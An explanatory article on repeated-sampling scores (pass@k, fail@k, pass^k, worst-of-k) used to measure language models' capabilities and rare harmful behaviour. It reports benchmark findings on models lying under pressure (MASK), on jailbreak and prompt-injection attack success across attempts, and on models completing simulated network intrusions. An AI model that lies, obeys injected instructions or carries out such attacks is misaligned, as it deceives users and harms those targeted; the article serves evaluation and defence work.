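# Repeated sampling (pass@k) as a measure of language models' worst-case behaviour, and its limits

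## Why the same prompt can give a safe answer once and a harmful one later

Repeated sampling means giving a language model the same prompt several times and scoring the responses as a group. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single response shows only one of the many things it could have written. To find out what a model can do at its best, or how badly it can behave, researchers often collect k responses per prompt and check whether at least one shows the ability or the misbehaviour. The best-known score of this kind is pass@k ("pass at k"), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It began as a measure of programming ability, and safety researchers now use the same calculation to look for harmful answers that a single test would usually miss.

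A run here is one response or, when the model works as an agent that uses tools over many steps, one complete attempt at a task. A judge (a program, another model or a person) decides whether the run shows the behaviour in question.

### How a model draws a response

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how each token is chosen. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. One token is then drawn at random according to those probabilities and added to the text, and the process repeats.

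A model samples each token based on all the earlier ones, so a chance difference near the start can change the whole response, even when the model and prompt are the same. Suppose someone asks for a phishing email, and the model gives 99% of the probability to first words that open a refusal and 1% to "Sure". A run that draws "Sure" is much more likely to comply, because the model is now continuing a response that begins with agreement, though it may still refuse a sentence later.

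Temperature controls how often a model samples unlikely tokens. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of 98.8% and 1.2% at temperature 0.5, and 75% and 25% at temperature 2. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), the model always picks the most likely token, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same response.

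Testing at temperature zero (greedy decoding) mostly hides the problem, since users normally meet the model at a higher setting. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* for choosing 0.8, the documented default of Ollama, a program for running open models. Greedy decoding also picks the most likely token, which may not be the safest. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports harmful responses at every temperature tested, and concludes that three or fewer runs at a conservative setting do not guarantee failure-free behaviour.

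The best temperature for finding a rare outcome also depends on how many times the tester runs the prompt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that one of their smaller models solved the most programming problems at temperature 0.2 with one attempt per problem, and at 0.8 with a hundred. Higher temperatures make the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of the hundred has to succeed. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the sampling settings.

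### A failure probability for each prompt

For a given model, prompt and settings, each run has some probability p of failing. For harmful answers, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define p as the probability that the judge labels a response sampled from the model for that prompt as harmful. Because this definition includes the judge, switching to a stricter one changes p even if the model stays the same.

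Running the prompt again can change the answer, but it does not change the underlying probability, p. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes this distinction for repeated attempts by agents. Similarly, each toss of a loaded coin can land heads or tails, but the coin's bias stays the same and only becomes apparent over many tosses.

This means that "does the model refuse this request?" has a yes-or-no answer only when p is exactly 0 or 1, which is not the case for most prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that a single run can only put a prompt's measured failure rate at 0 or 1. A prompt with p = 0.2 will therefore look safe to about four in five testers who run it once, and unsafe to the rest.

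These probabilities vary widely from prompt to prompt. Chen and colleagues give three example programming problems for which a single run of their model produced a working program with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Harmful answers can be much rarer. Angell and colleagues report requests for which the first harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more runs.

### The chance of at least one failure in k runs

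Suppose a prompt fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one tells nothing about the next. A single run is then safe with probability 1 − p. For k runs all to be safe, each of them has to be, and for independent events the probabilities multiply, which gives (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one run fails:

P(at least one failure in k runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

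| Failure probability p | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | 99.997% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Ten runs are much more likely than one to catch a failure that happens about one time in ten. They are still nearly useless for a failure that happens one time in a thousand, because 99 in 100 such tests would find no failure. When p times k is small, the chance of catching a failure is roughly p times k, so ten runs are only about ten times as likely to catch it as one. Catching a failure with 95% probability takes about 3/p runs, or 29, 299 and 2,995 runs for the three rows of the table.

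Multiplying p by k to estimate the probability of at least one harmful output becomes less accurate as the product approaches 1. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and multiply these to get 1. That is the expected number of harmful outputs per day, but the probability of at least one on a given day is only about 63%.

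Nguyen and colleagues apply the formula to jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques meant to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. A reported success rate of 60% may therefore come from a strong attack or from a weak one repeated many times, and readers need the number of attempts to tell which.

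Testers can break the conditions of independence and constant p without noticing. Many jailbreak methods rewrite the prompt after each refusal, so p changes from one attempt to the next. Agents can leave altered files behind, so unless the tester resets the environment, the second run starts from a different state. Jiang and colleagues describe a cruder mistake, in which the software behind a coding benchmark treated the unit tests (small automatic checks) on a single program as separate runs. Two invented agents that each passed 40% of their checks then got pass@5 scores of 0.976 and 1.000, only because the first had ten checks and the second had five. Checks on one program tend to pass or fail together, and counting them as runs does not show what a second program would look like.

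### From pass@k to fail@k

At-least-one scoring came out of research on generated code, where a wrong program does little harm if a test can reject it. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turned pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary language, into C++. They allowed it B attempts per program and reported the "success rate at B", the share of programs it got right within those attempts. With 100 attempts, the best version reached 44.7%. The system tried its candidates from most to least probable, so the attempts were not independent random runs and the formula above does not apply.

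Chen and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, credited the idea to Kulal's group, called it pass@k and applied it to random draws. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 Python problems with one run each and 70.2% with a hundred. (They made 200 runs per problem and computed the score from all of them, with an estimator that avoids the bias of putting a measured success rate straight into the formula.)

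Researchers had by then already counted failures in the same way, although the "@k" notation for failures caught on later. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took the beginnings of sentences from the web as prompts and had several models continue each one 25 times. They recorded the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations and how often at least one was toxic. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, produced at least one toxic continuation for half of the non-toxic prompts.

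Four scores have come out of this, and they are easy to mix up:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, averaged over tasks.
- fail@k is the probability that at least one of k runs fails, averaged over prompts. Some authors call it the attack success rate at k, or P(lie)@k when the failure is a lie.
- pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed, again averaged. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer-service agents, which have to work every time.
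- The worst-of-k score is for graded responses. It takes the lowest of the k grades on each prompt and averages those over the prompts.

Pass@k is calculated for each problem first and then averaged. For the three Codex problems above, pass@10 is practically 100%, 84% and 5%, an average of 63%. Averaging the three single-run probabilities first and putting the result into the formula would give 99%, which is far too high because the easier problems don't raise the chance of solving the hard one.

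### One prompt, two failures in ten runs

If a model fails on two of ten runs of the same prompt and answers acceptably on the other eight, pass@10 is 1 because at least one run succeeded. Fail@10 is also 1 because at least one run failed, and pass^10 is 0 because not all of them succeeded. The same ten responses get the best possible score on pass@10 and the worst possible score on pass^10, and neither score would change if the model had failed nine times instead of two.

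Two failures in ten runs do not establish that p is 0.2. If p were 0.2, new groups of runs on this prompt would give the following results.

| Runs k | pass@k | fail@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 89.3% | 10.7% |

At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the success rate, as Yao and colleagues note. They diverge as k increases. For independent runs, pass^k on one prompt is the single-run success probability raised to the power k, so it falls quickly even for a fairly dependable system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of single runs but succeeds on three runs in a row only about 42% of the time.

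In every row of the table, fail@k and pass^k add up to 100% because each run here either succeeds or fails. Real runs can also end in an error message, an answer to a different question, or gibberish, and the tester has to decide how to count those. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business agents, counts system errors as unsuccessful runs and otherwise checks only whether the agent made exactly the required changes. In a safety test, gibberish in reply to a request for a weapon is neither useful nor harmful, so if pass^k counts useful answers and fail@k counts harmful ones, the two no longer add up to 100%.

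Grading answers on a scale keeps some of the information that a yes-or-no verdict discards. Suppose the eight acceptable answers each earned 5 points out of 5, and the two failures earned 2 and 1. The mean is 4.3, which looks fine, but the worst-of-ten score is 1. If the poorer failure had also earned 2, the worst-of-ten score would have risen to 2, while fail@10 would not have changed. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) scores models this way on 60 clinical cases with ten answers each, drawing k of the ten grades at random and keeping the lowest. If the only grades are 1 for success and 0 for failure, the lowest grade is 1 exactly when every run succeeded, so the worst-of-k score becomes pass^k. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) defines pass@k as the average of each task's highest result and pass^k as the average of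 its lowest.

### When the best run is the worst case

"Best" and "worst" in these scores depend on what the tester counts as success, which in safety work is often the opposite of what people want from the model. In the jailbreak tests of Nguyen and colleagues, a request counts as a success if any of up to K responses gives the attacker what he asked for, so the highest-scoring response is the most harmful one. The same is true of a test of whether a model can write a working cyberattack. If two runs in ten produce one, a capability report would list pass@10 as 1 and a safety report would list fail@10 as 1, based on the same two runs.

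An attacker may not end up with the best run. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests in advance pick the best of k attempts. An attacker who wants a working exploit has something close to that oracle, since he can run each candidate and keep the one that works. Ten conflicting recipes for a dangerous chemical are much harder to check, so the best of ten probably overstates the help an attacker gets from them.

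## How a test that scores the worst of ten responses is built

Such a test runs a model ten times on the same prompt, judges each response, and combines the ten verdicts into one. The score depends as much on what the testers count as a failure and how they combine the verdicts as it does on the sampling. Two tests that both report a "@10" score may differ considerably in both.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty by putting models in situations that reward a false statement and checking whether they contradict what they otherwise seem to believe. The main score uses one run per prompt. A stricter fail@10 score, called Lying@10 or P(Lie)@10, uses ten runs per prompt and counts a lie as a failure.

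### Choosing the prompts

Ren and colleagues published 1,000 of MASK's 1,500 examples and kept the rest private to check for overfitting, where a model does well on published questions only because its developers tuned it to them. Each example starts from a proposition that anyone can check, such as "the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". A pressure prompt then gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as a request for a press statement on behalf of someone the true figure would embarrass.

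People wrote the pressure prompts by hand because automatically generated ones were poor and repetitive. The writers avoided obvious fiction and placeholder names such as "ABC Company", which could make the prompt look like a test. They also avoided phrases like "new evidence suggests", because such evidence could change the model's belief, and a statement that matches its new belief would not be a lie.

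OpenAI's o3-mini also screened each prompt, and one criterion was that an AI had actually answered it deceptively. Ren and colleagues dropped or rewrote prompts that failed. This is sensible for comparing models, since a prompt on which no model ever lies can't distinguish them. But it means that a P(Lie)@10 of 50% would not imply that the model lies in anywhere near half of its ordinary conversations.

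The selection of attacks can also put one model at a disadvantage. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), the safety report published with that model, includes results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. The benchmark's attacks came from a competition in which people tried to break several models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic warns that Gemini's result is not directly comparable, because an attack developed against Gemini is more likely to work on it.

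For its worst-of-k test, *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* used a random sample of two cases for each of its 30 criteria rather than all 2,069 cases. Ten answers to each of the 60 sampled cases come to 600 per model, compared with 20,690 for the full set. However, two cases per criterion are too few to show which criterion a model is unreliable on.

### Runs and sampling settings

For Lying@10, Ren and colleagues run the same pressure prompt ten times. They don't state the temperature in their description of the procedure, which makes the result harder to reproduce. The medical benchmark used a temperature of 1.0 and the default for every other setting.

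The number of runs per prompt, n, can be larger than k. In MASK both are ten, so each prompt gets one group of ten runs and one verdict. On some prompts, that verdict depends largely on chance. If a model lies on 7% of its runs for a prompt, about 52% of groups of ten contain a lie, so a second tester who repeats the ten runs has a nearly even chance of getting the opposite verdict. Much of this variation averages out over 1,500 prompts, so the overall score is steadier than the verdict on any one prompt.

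### What counts as a lie

Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made with the intent that someone else accept it as true. A model that says something false may simply be mistaken, so they have to find out what it believes before they can say whether it lied.

To establish what the model believes, the test uses separate, neutral questions that put no pressure on it. The model gets the same direct question three times and, if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, two indirect questions about related details. If the answers agree, the shared answer counts as the model's belief. Otherwise the result is recorded as "no belief". One group of examples states the relevant facts in the prompt and needs no belief questions.

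Ren and colleagues acknowledge that whether language models really believe anything is disputed. In the test, "belief" means an answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards another.

A second language model then acts as judge. It reads each response and extracts the position that the response takes on the proposition, if any. "Some people say" does not count as a position, while "all scientific evidence indicates" does. An ordinary program compares the extracted statement with the extracted belief. Ren and colleagues tried the simpler approach of asking the judge directly whether the two agreed, and found it unreliable. (Even with the extraction step, the automated result matched their manual labels on only 86.4% of 150 examples.)

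MASK compares a model's response under pressure with the model's belief, not with the truth. A model that consistently puts the poverty rate below 5%, even under pressure, is wrong but honest. If the same model gave the correct figure under pressure, MASK would record a lie. The test infers intent to mislead from the situation in the prompt rather than checking for it in each response, which is why the prompts had to exclude jokes and fiction.

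As Ren and colleagues describe it, Lying@10 repeats only the pressure prompt, so a mistake in establishing the model's belief would affect all ten comparisons. If the judge records the wrong belief, the test can count ten honest responses as lies.

### Evasions and refusals

Models under pressure often avoid the question, so a MASK run can be honest, a lie, or evasive. Ren and colleagues do not count evasions as lies, nor cases where the model has no consistent belief.

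The headline honesty score is one minus P(Lie), so a model that dodged every question would get 100%. The full results also list P(honest), the share of examples on which the model openly stated its belief, and the dodging model would score zero on that. Which number matters more depends on the use. Someone worried about disinformation may be content with a refusal, but a customer who asks whether a product has a known defect isn't much helped by an answer that changes the subject.

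The tester must also decide whether to count cases where the model has no consistent belief. If a model lies on 40 of 100 examples and has no consistent belief on another 20, it lies on 40% of all examples, or 50% of those where a lie was possible. Ren and colleagues calculated both rates. Over all examples, models trained with more computing power tended to lie more often. When the researchers left out the no-belief cases, which are more common in small models, this tendency weakened on the single-run score and disappeared on the ten-run score.

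### Turning ten verdicts into one

Once each of the ten runs has a verdict, Ren and colleagues apply two rules. If any run contradicts the belief, the example counts as lying. If none does, the majority decides between honest and evasive. For some possible sets of ten runs this gives:

| Lies | Honest | Evasive | Verdict at ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Lying |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | Lying |
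| 1 | 0 | 9 | Lying |
| 0 | 6 | 4 | Honest |
| 0 | 4 | 6 | Evasive |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | The published rules don't cover a tie |

By design, a single lie outweighs nine honest answers. The rule for honesty is much more lenient, since six honest runs out of ten are enough if the other four are only evasive. P(honest)@10 is therefore not the probability that all ten runs are honest, although Ren and colleagues present it under the heading "Consistently Honest Metric". If a model never lies on some prompt but answers honestly 60% of the time and evades the rest, all ten runs would be honest in only 0.6% of groups, while the majority vote would call the model honest in about 63%, even without counting ties.

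The three shares also can't be calculated from one another. P(Lie)@10 and P(honest)@10 don't add up to 100%, because the rest is evasions and missing beliefs, and a model can lower its P(Lie)@10 by becoming either more honest or more evasive.

### Keeping the lowest grade

Yes-or-no verdicts work better for lying than for medical advice, which can be partly right, so the medical benchmark grades each answer between 0 and 1. Eight of its 17 safety criteria cover acts that are absolutely prohibited, such as giving codeine to a child, and an answer gets either 0 or 1 on each. On the other nine, an answer earns points for each element of a good answer it contains. For example, an answer with only the first of three elements worth 5, 4 and 3 points gets 5 out of 12, or 0.42.

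The medical benchmark uses a worst-of-k score called Worst@k, credited to HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of answers to health questions. The testers draw the k grades for each case without replacement, so no answer can be picked twice.

It's possible to calculate the expected lowest grade exactly, without drawing anything. Sort the n grades of one case from the lowest, s₁, to the highest, sₙ. Grade number i is the lowest in a group of k when the group contains it and its other k − 1 members all come from the n − i grades further up the list. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items out of a, this gives:

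expected lowest grade = sum over i of sᵢ × C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)

Take the earlier example of eight grades of 5, one of 2 and one of 1. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten. In 36 of them the lowest grade is 1, in 28 it is 2, and in the remaining 56 it is 5. The expected lowest grade is (36 × 1 + 28 × 2 + 56 × 5) / 120 = 3.1. Doing the same for other values of k gives a curve:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
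|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lowest grade | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

At k = 1 the score is the mean grade. At k = 10 only one group is possible, so the score for the case is its single lowest grade, and one unlucky answer or one grading mistake can determine it. The scores for values of k in between average over many groups and are steadier, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve.

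*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* reports that all six models scored lower as k increased. MedGPT, a specialised medical model, had the highest score at every k, but its score still fell by about a third by k = 10. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.6 and 0.8 up to k = 3 and about 0.4 at k = 10, while OpenAI's o3 was already near 0.4 at k = 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost two thirds of their scores.

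Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended below 0.1, the lowest of the six. Its average on the full benchmark was already low, at no more than 0.37 on any of the 30 criteria, so the final score doesn't by itself show extreme inconsistency. A worst-of-k score depends on both how good a model usually is and how much its answers vary, and only a comparison with the score at k = 1 can distinguish the two effects.

There are three reasons to be careful with the ranking. DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers and was also one of the models under test. MedGPT belongs to Medlinker, which employs nine of the paper's authors. Although the main benchmark gives dangerous mistakes up to five times the weight of minor ones, the worst-of-k score is a plain average over cases, so a low grade for missing a fatal drug interaction lowers it no more than an equally low grade on a routine question.

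### Repeating one attack, or trying fifteen

In security tests, "ten attempts" may mean ten tries of the same attack or ten different attacks. The attack is usually a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured the effect of repeating each attack up to 25 times. The agent tested was based on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the attacks were aimed at five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt at each attack and 80% after 25. If every attempt had had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The 80% rate therefore implies that the agent resisted some of the attacks almost every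 time, and that repeating those further would have achieved little.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models that the company launched in December 2026, appears to vary the attack. iAfrica, drawing on a TechCrunch report, gives the share of cases in which attackers compromised a model "within 15 attacks", from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays the same report, describes these as 15 *different* attacks. If that is right, the score measures how often at least one of 15 different attacks works, and a model could do well on it even if each attack would work with enough repetition.

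Suppose 15 attacks have an average success rate of 1 in 15 on a single attempt, or 6.7%. That average could come from 15 attacks that each work 1 time in 15, or from one attack that always works and 14 that never do.

| The 15 attacks | One attack, picked at random, run 15 times | All 15 attacks, run once each |
|---|---|---|
| Each works on 1 in 15 attempts | 64% | 64% |
| One always works, 14 never do | 6.7% | 100% |

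Trying fifteen different attacks once each is at least as likely to succeed as picking one of them at random and repeating it fifteen times, even though the average success rate per attempt is the same. The size of the advantage depends on how much the attacks differ in strength. Scores from the two methods are therefore not interchangeable, even though both are scores "at 15".

Both kinds of test correspond to real threats. Anthropic points out that a single injection on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. The attacker then repeats one attack without extra effort, and k is the number of agents that visit. An attacker who targets a particular company is more likely to try several approaches, and may have to stop after a few because failed attempts can attract attention.

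The Gray Swan benchmark in the Claude Opus 5 system card probably resembles the one behind the tracker, since it also tests for prompt injection and stops at 15 attempts. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept attacks that worked on several models. Against Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with up to 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

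As with the Codex problems, putting the average single-attempt rate into the formula would give too high a score, about 38% for GPT-5.6 Sol instead of the measured 20.0%. The gap suggests that successful attacks cluster in scenarios where the model is weak, while it resists attacks in many of the others. Anthropic does not explain how it picked the 15 attacks for each calculation from the pool, and that choice would also affect the result.

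Duplicates can be hard to remove. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes research in which automated tools produced thousands of successful attacks that were mostly rewordings of a few techniques. A count of attacks can therefore greatly overstate their variety.

Some tests go further and let the attacker learn. For its coding and computer-use tests, Anthropic used a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks by practising on the test scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. It reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. With Opus 5 in its extended-thinking mode and no added safeguards, the success rate per attempt was almost the same in both settings:

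| Setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |

In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, which a developer could examine and perhaps fix. In the coding test, about 45 successes were spread over a third of the scenarios. The share of attempts that succeed can also fall while the number of scenarios with a success rises. When Anthropic added a safeguard to another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful coding attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11, though changes this small may well be chance.

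### What a report has to state

A model can look much safer or less safe depending on the number of attempts, and any of the resulting figures could be reported as "the attack success rate". The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's rate on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists the tracker's 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon as a plain success rate, without mentioning the 15 attacks behind it. Readers would naturally take it as the risk from one attack, which is probably several times lower. Gray Swan has also used similar wording for success rates per attempt, in a post by Dziemian (2026) on its public prompt-injection competition, which covered more than 272,000 attempts. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents and found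 results at several attempt counts for Claude Opus 4.8 but only a single score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on OpenAI's own internal test. Those figures can't be used to rank the two models.

To interpret a k-fold score, a reader needs at least the following:

- The values of k and n, and whether the percentage refers to attempts or to prompts with at least one failure.
- What changed from one run to the next. It may be only the random sampling, or the attack, or the attacker's whole approach after each refusal.
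- The model version, the temperature and the other sampling settings, as well as any safeguards around the model. In the Gray Swan comparison, Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some.
- How the testers chose the prompts or attacks, and which models they used in choosing them.
- What the judge counts as a failure, and what the testers do with refusals, evasions, technical errors and ties.

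If testers publish the number of failures or the full set of grades for each prompt, anyone can calculate the score for a smaller k or apply a different rule to the same runs.

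## Best-of-k and all-of-k scores in tests of capability and reliability

A tester who wants to know whether a model can break into a company's network has good reason to look at its best attempt. One complete attack in ten attempts shows that the model can do it, while ten failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, since an eleventh attempt might have worked.

Someone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 for a simulated attack by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, a model that succeeded once in fifteen attempts would cost an attacker about $2,500 per success, which a small criminal group could afford.

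An attacker can easily tell whether he has taken over a network, but he may not get another chance if he fails. Best-of-k scores therefore apply better to attackers who practise on a copy of the target or go after many companies at once than to an attacker who gets a single try at a well-guarded bank.

### Three successes in ten attempts

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of this kind from April 2026. The test uses a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, the network has around 20 machines and the agent starts without login credentials.

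Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced, was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a later version of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder had reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 from an earlier AISI evaluation.

In ten attempts, the observed success rate can differ greatly from the true one by chance. An exact binomial interval gives the range of success probabilities compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower end of the 95% interval is the success probability at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the one at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

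| Model | Finished | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, earlier report | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

These results show that both models can complete the attack under the conditions of the test, but not that the newer Mythos checkpoint completes it more often than the older one. If nine successes fell at random among two groups of ten attempts, the split would be at least as uneven as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The testers would need roughly 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

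In the May results, the newer checkpoint also finished AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before. The case for progress therefore rests much more on the two networks together than on the increase from three to six.

A best-of-ten score would hide all of this, because every row of the table has at least one success and would get a pass@10 of 1. AISI publishes the number of successful attempts and the average number of steps completed, which includes progress made in failed attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in April, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

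### When the model never succeeds

"Cooling Tower" also shows how little evidence a failure can provide about a model's ability. It simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview didn't finish it, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Even without such an obstacle, ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success probability of up to 31%.

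A larger token budget per attempt may reveal more of a model's capability than additional attempts would. For its shorter cyber tasks, AISI normally allows a model 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within that limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once the testers removed the limit. On the simulated networks, the limit was 100 million tokens, and AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that point. Reports of a best-of-k score should therefore state the token budget per attempt as well as the number of attempts.

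The number of attempts also has to be the same for every model if anyone is going to compare their best runs. AISI's April chart of "The Last Ones" shows the range from the worst run to the best for each model. At the full budget it covers ten runs of Mythos Preview but only five of Claude Opus 4.5. If two models were equally good, the one with ten runs would have the best run of all about two times in three, simply because it had more chances. (The averages in the chart don't have this bias, though the average of five runs is less precise.)

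By December 2026, two models had succeeded repeatedly on a harder AISI network called "Zero Energy", which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The exact confidence intervals for the two Astra models' success rates start at 74% and 72%, so these are findings about reliability as well as capability.

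An all-of-k score can depend heavily on how a single run is counted. AISI left out GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run because an unrelated infrastructure problem had cut it short, which seems fair for a test of what the model can do. If technical errors counted as failures, the model would have 11 successes in 12 runs. Only one of the twelve possible groups of eleven runs would then be free of failures, so the model's pass^11 would drop from 1 to about 0.08.

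The models achieved this perfect record under the same conditions in every run. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. Help Net Security adds that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Twelve successes are strong evidence of how the models perform from that starting position, but repeating the test a hundred times would not show how often they succeed from outside.

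### When every run has to work

Retries are much less useful when an agent handles a customer's refund, because a correct second attempt doesn't bring back money sent to the wrong account. Yao and colleagues introduced their all-of-k score, pass^k, for work like this.

τ-bench, a benchmark from 2024, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow the company's written policy. At the end, a program checks that the database matches the one correct result and that the agent told the customer the necessary facts. Every run of a task uses the same instructions and starting database, but the simulated customer may phrase things differently, so pass^k measures whether the agent copes with that variation as well as with its own randomness.

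With c successes in n runs of a task, the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes is:

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For the earlier example of eight successes in ten runs, pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61% of single runs in the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, each with a 61% chance of success, its pass^8 would have been lower still, at about 2%. So GPT-4o must have succeeded almost every time on a fair number of tasks and done poorly on many others.

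Yao and colleagues also used repeated runs to check the tasks. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with an older model and examined the tasks that it rarely or never completed, in case the instructions were ambiguous. A task with a wrong answer key would otherwise look like one the model can never do. Runs that pass when they should fail are harder to catch this way. For example, an agent would pass if it issued the right refund without asking the customer to confirm it, although the policy required confirmation. Even a perfect pass^k could therefore overstate how well an agent follows the rules.

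### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

Thinkingbox, the 2026 benchmark described in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, works in a similar way on a larger scale. It has 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal support desk. Researchers, most of them at Microsoft or on internships there, ran 18 models 20 times on every task, which comes to 10,140 runs per model. Five of the models show how differently two scores can rank them:

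| Model | Successful runs | Tasks solved at least once in 20 runs | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeed on almost the same share of single runs. But GPT-6 Astra always solved 231 tasks and never solved 147, compared with 68 and 31 for Kimi-K3. A company that wants an agent to work unattended on tasks it has already been tested on would probably prefer GPT-6 Astra. If someone can check each result and retry failures, Kimi-K3 will eventually solve more tasks.

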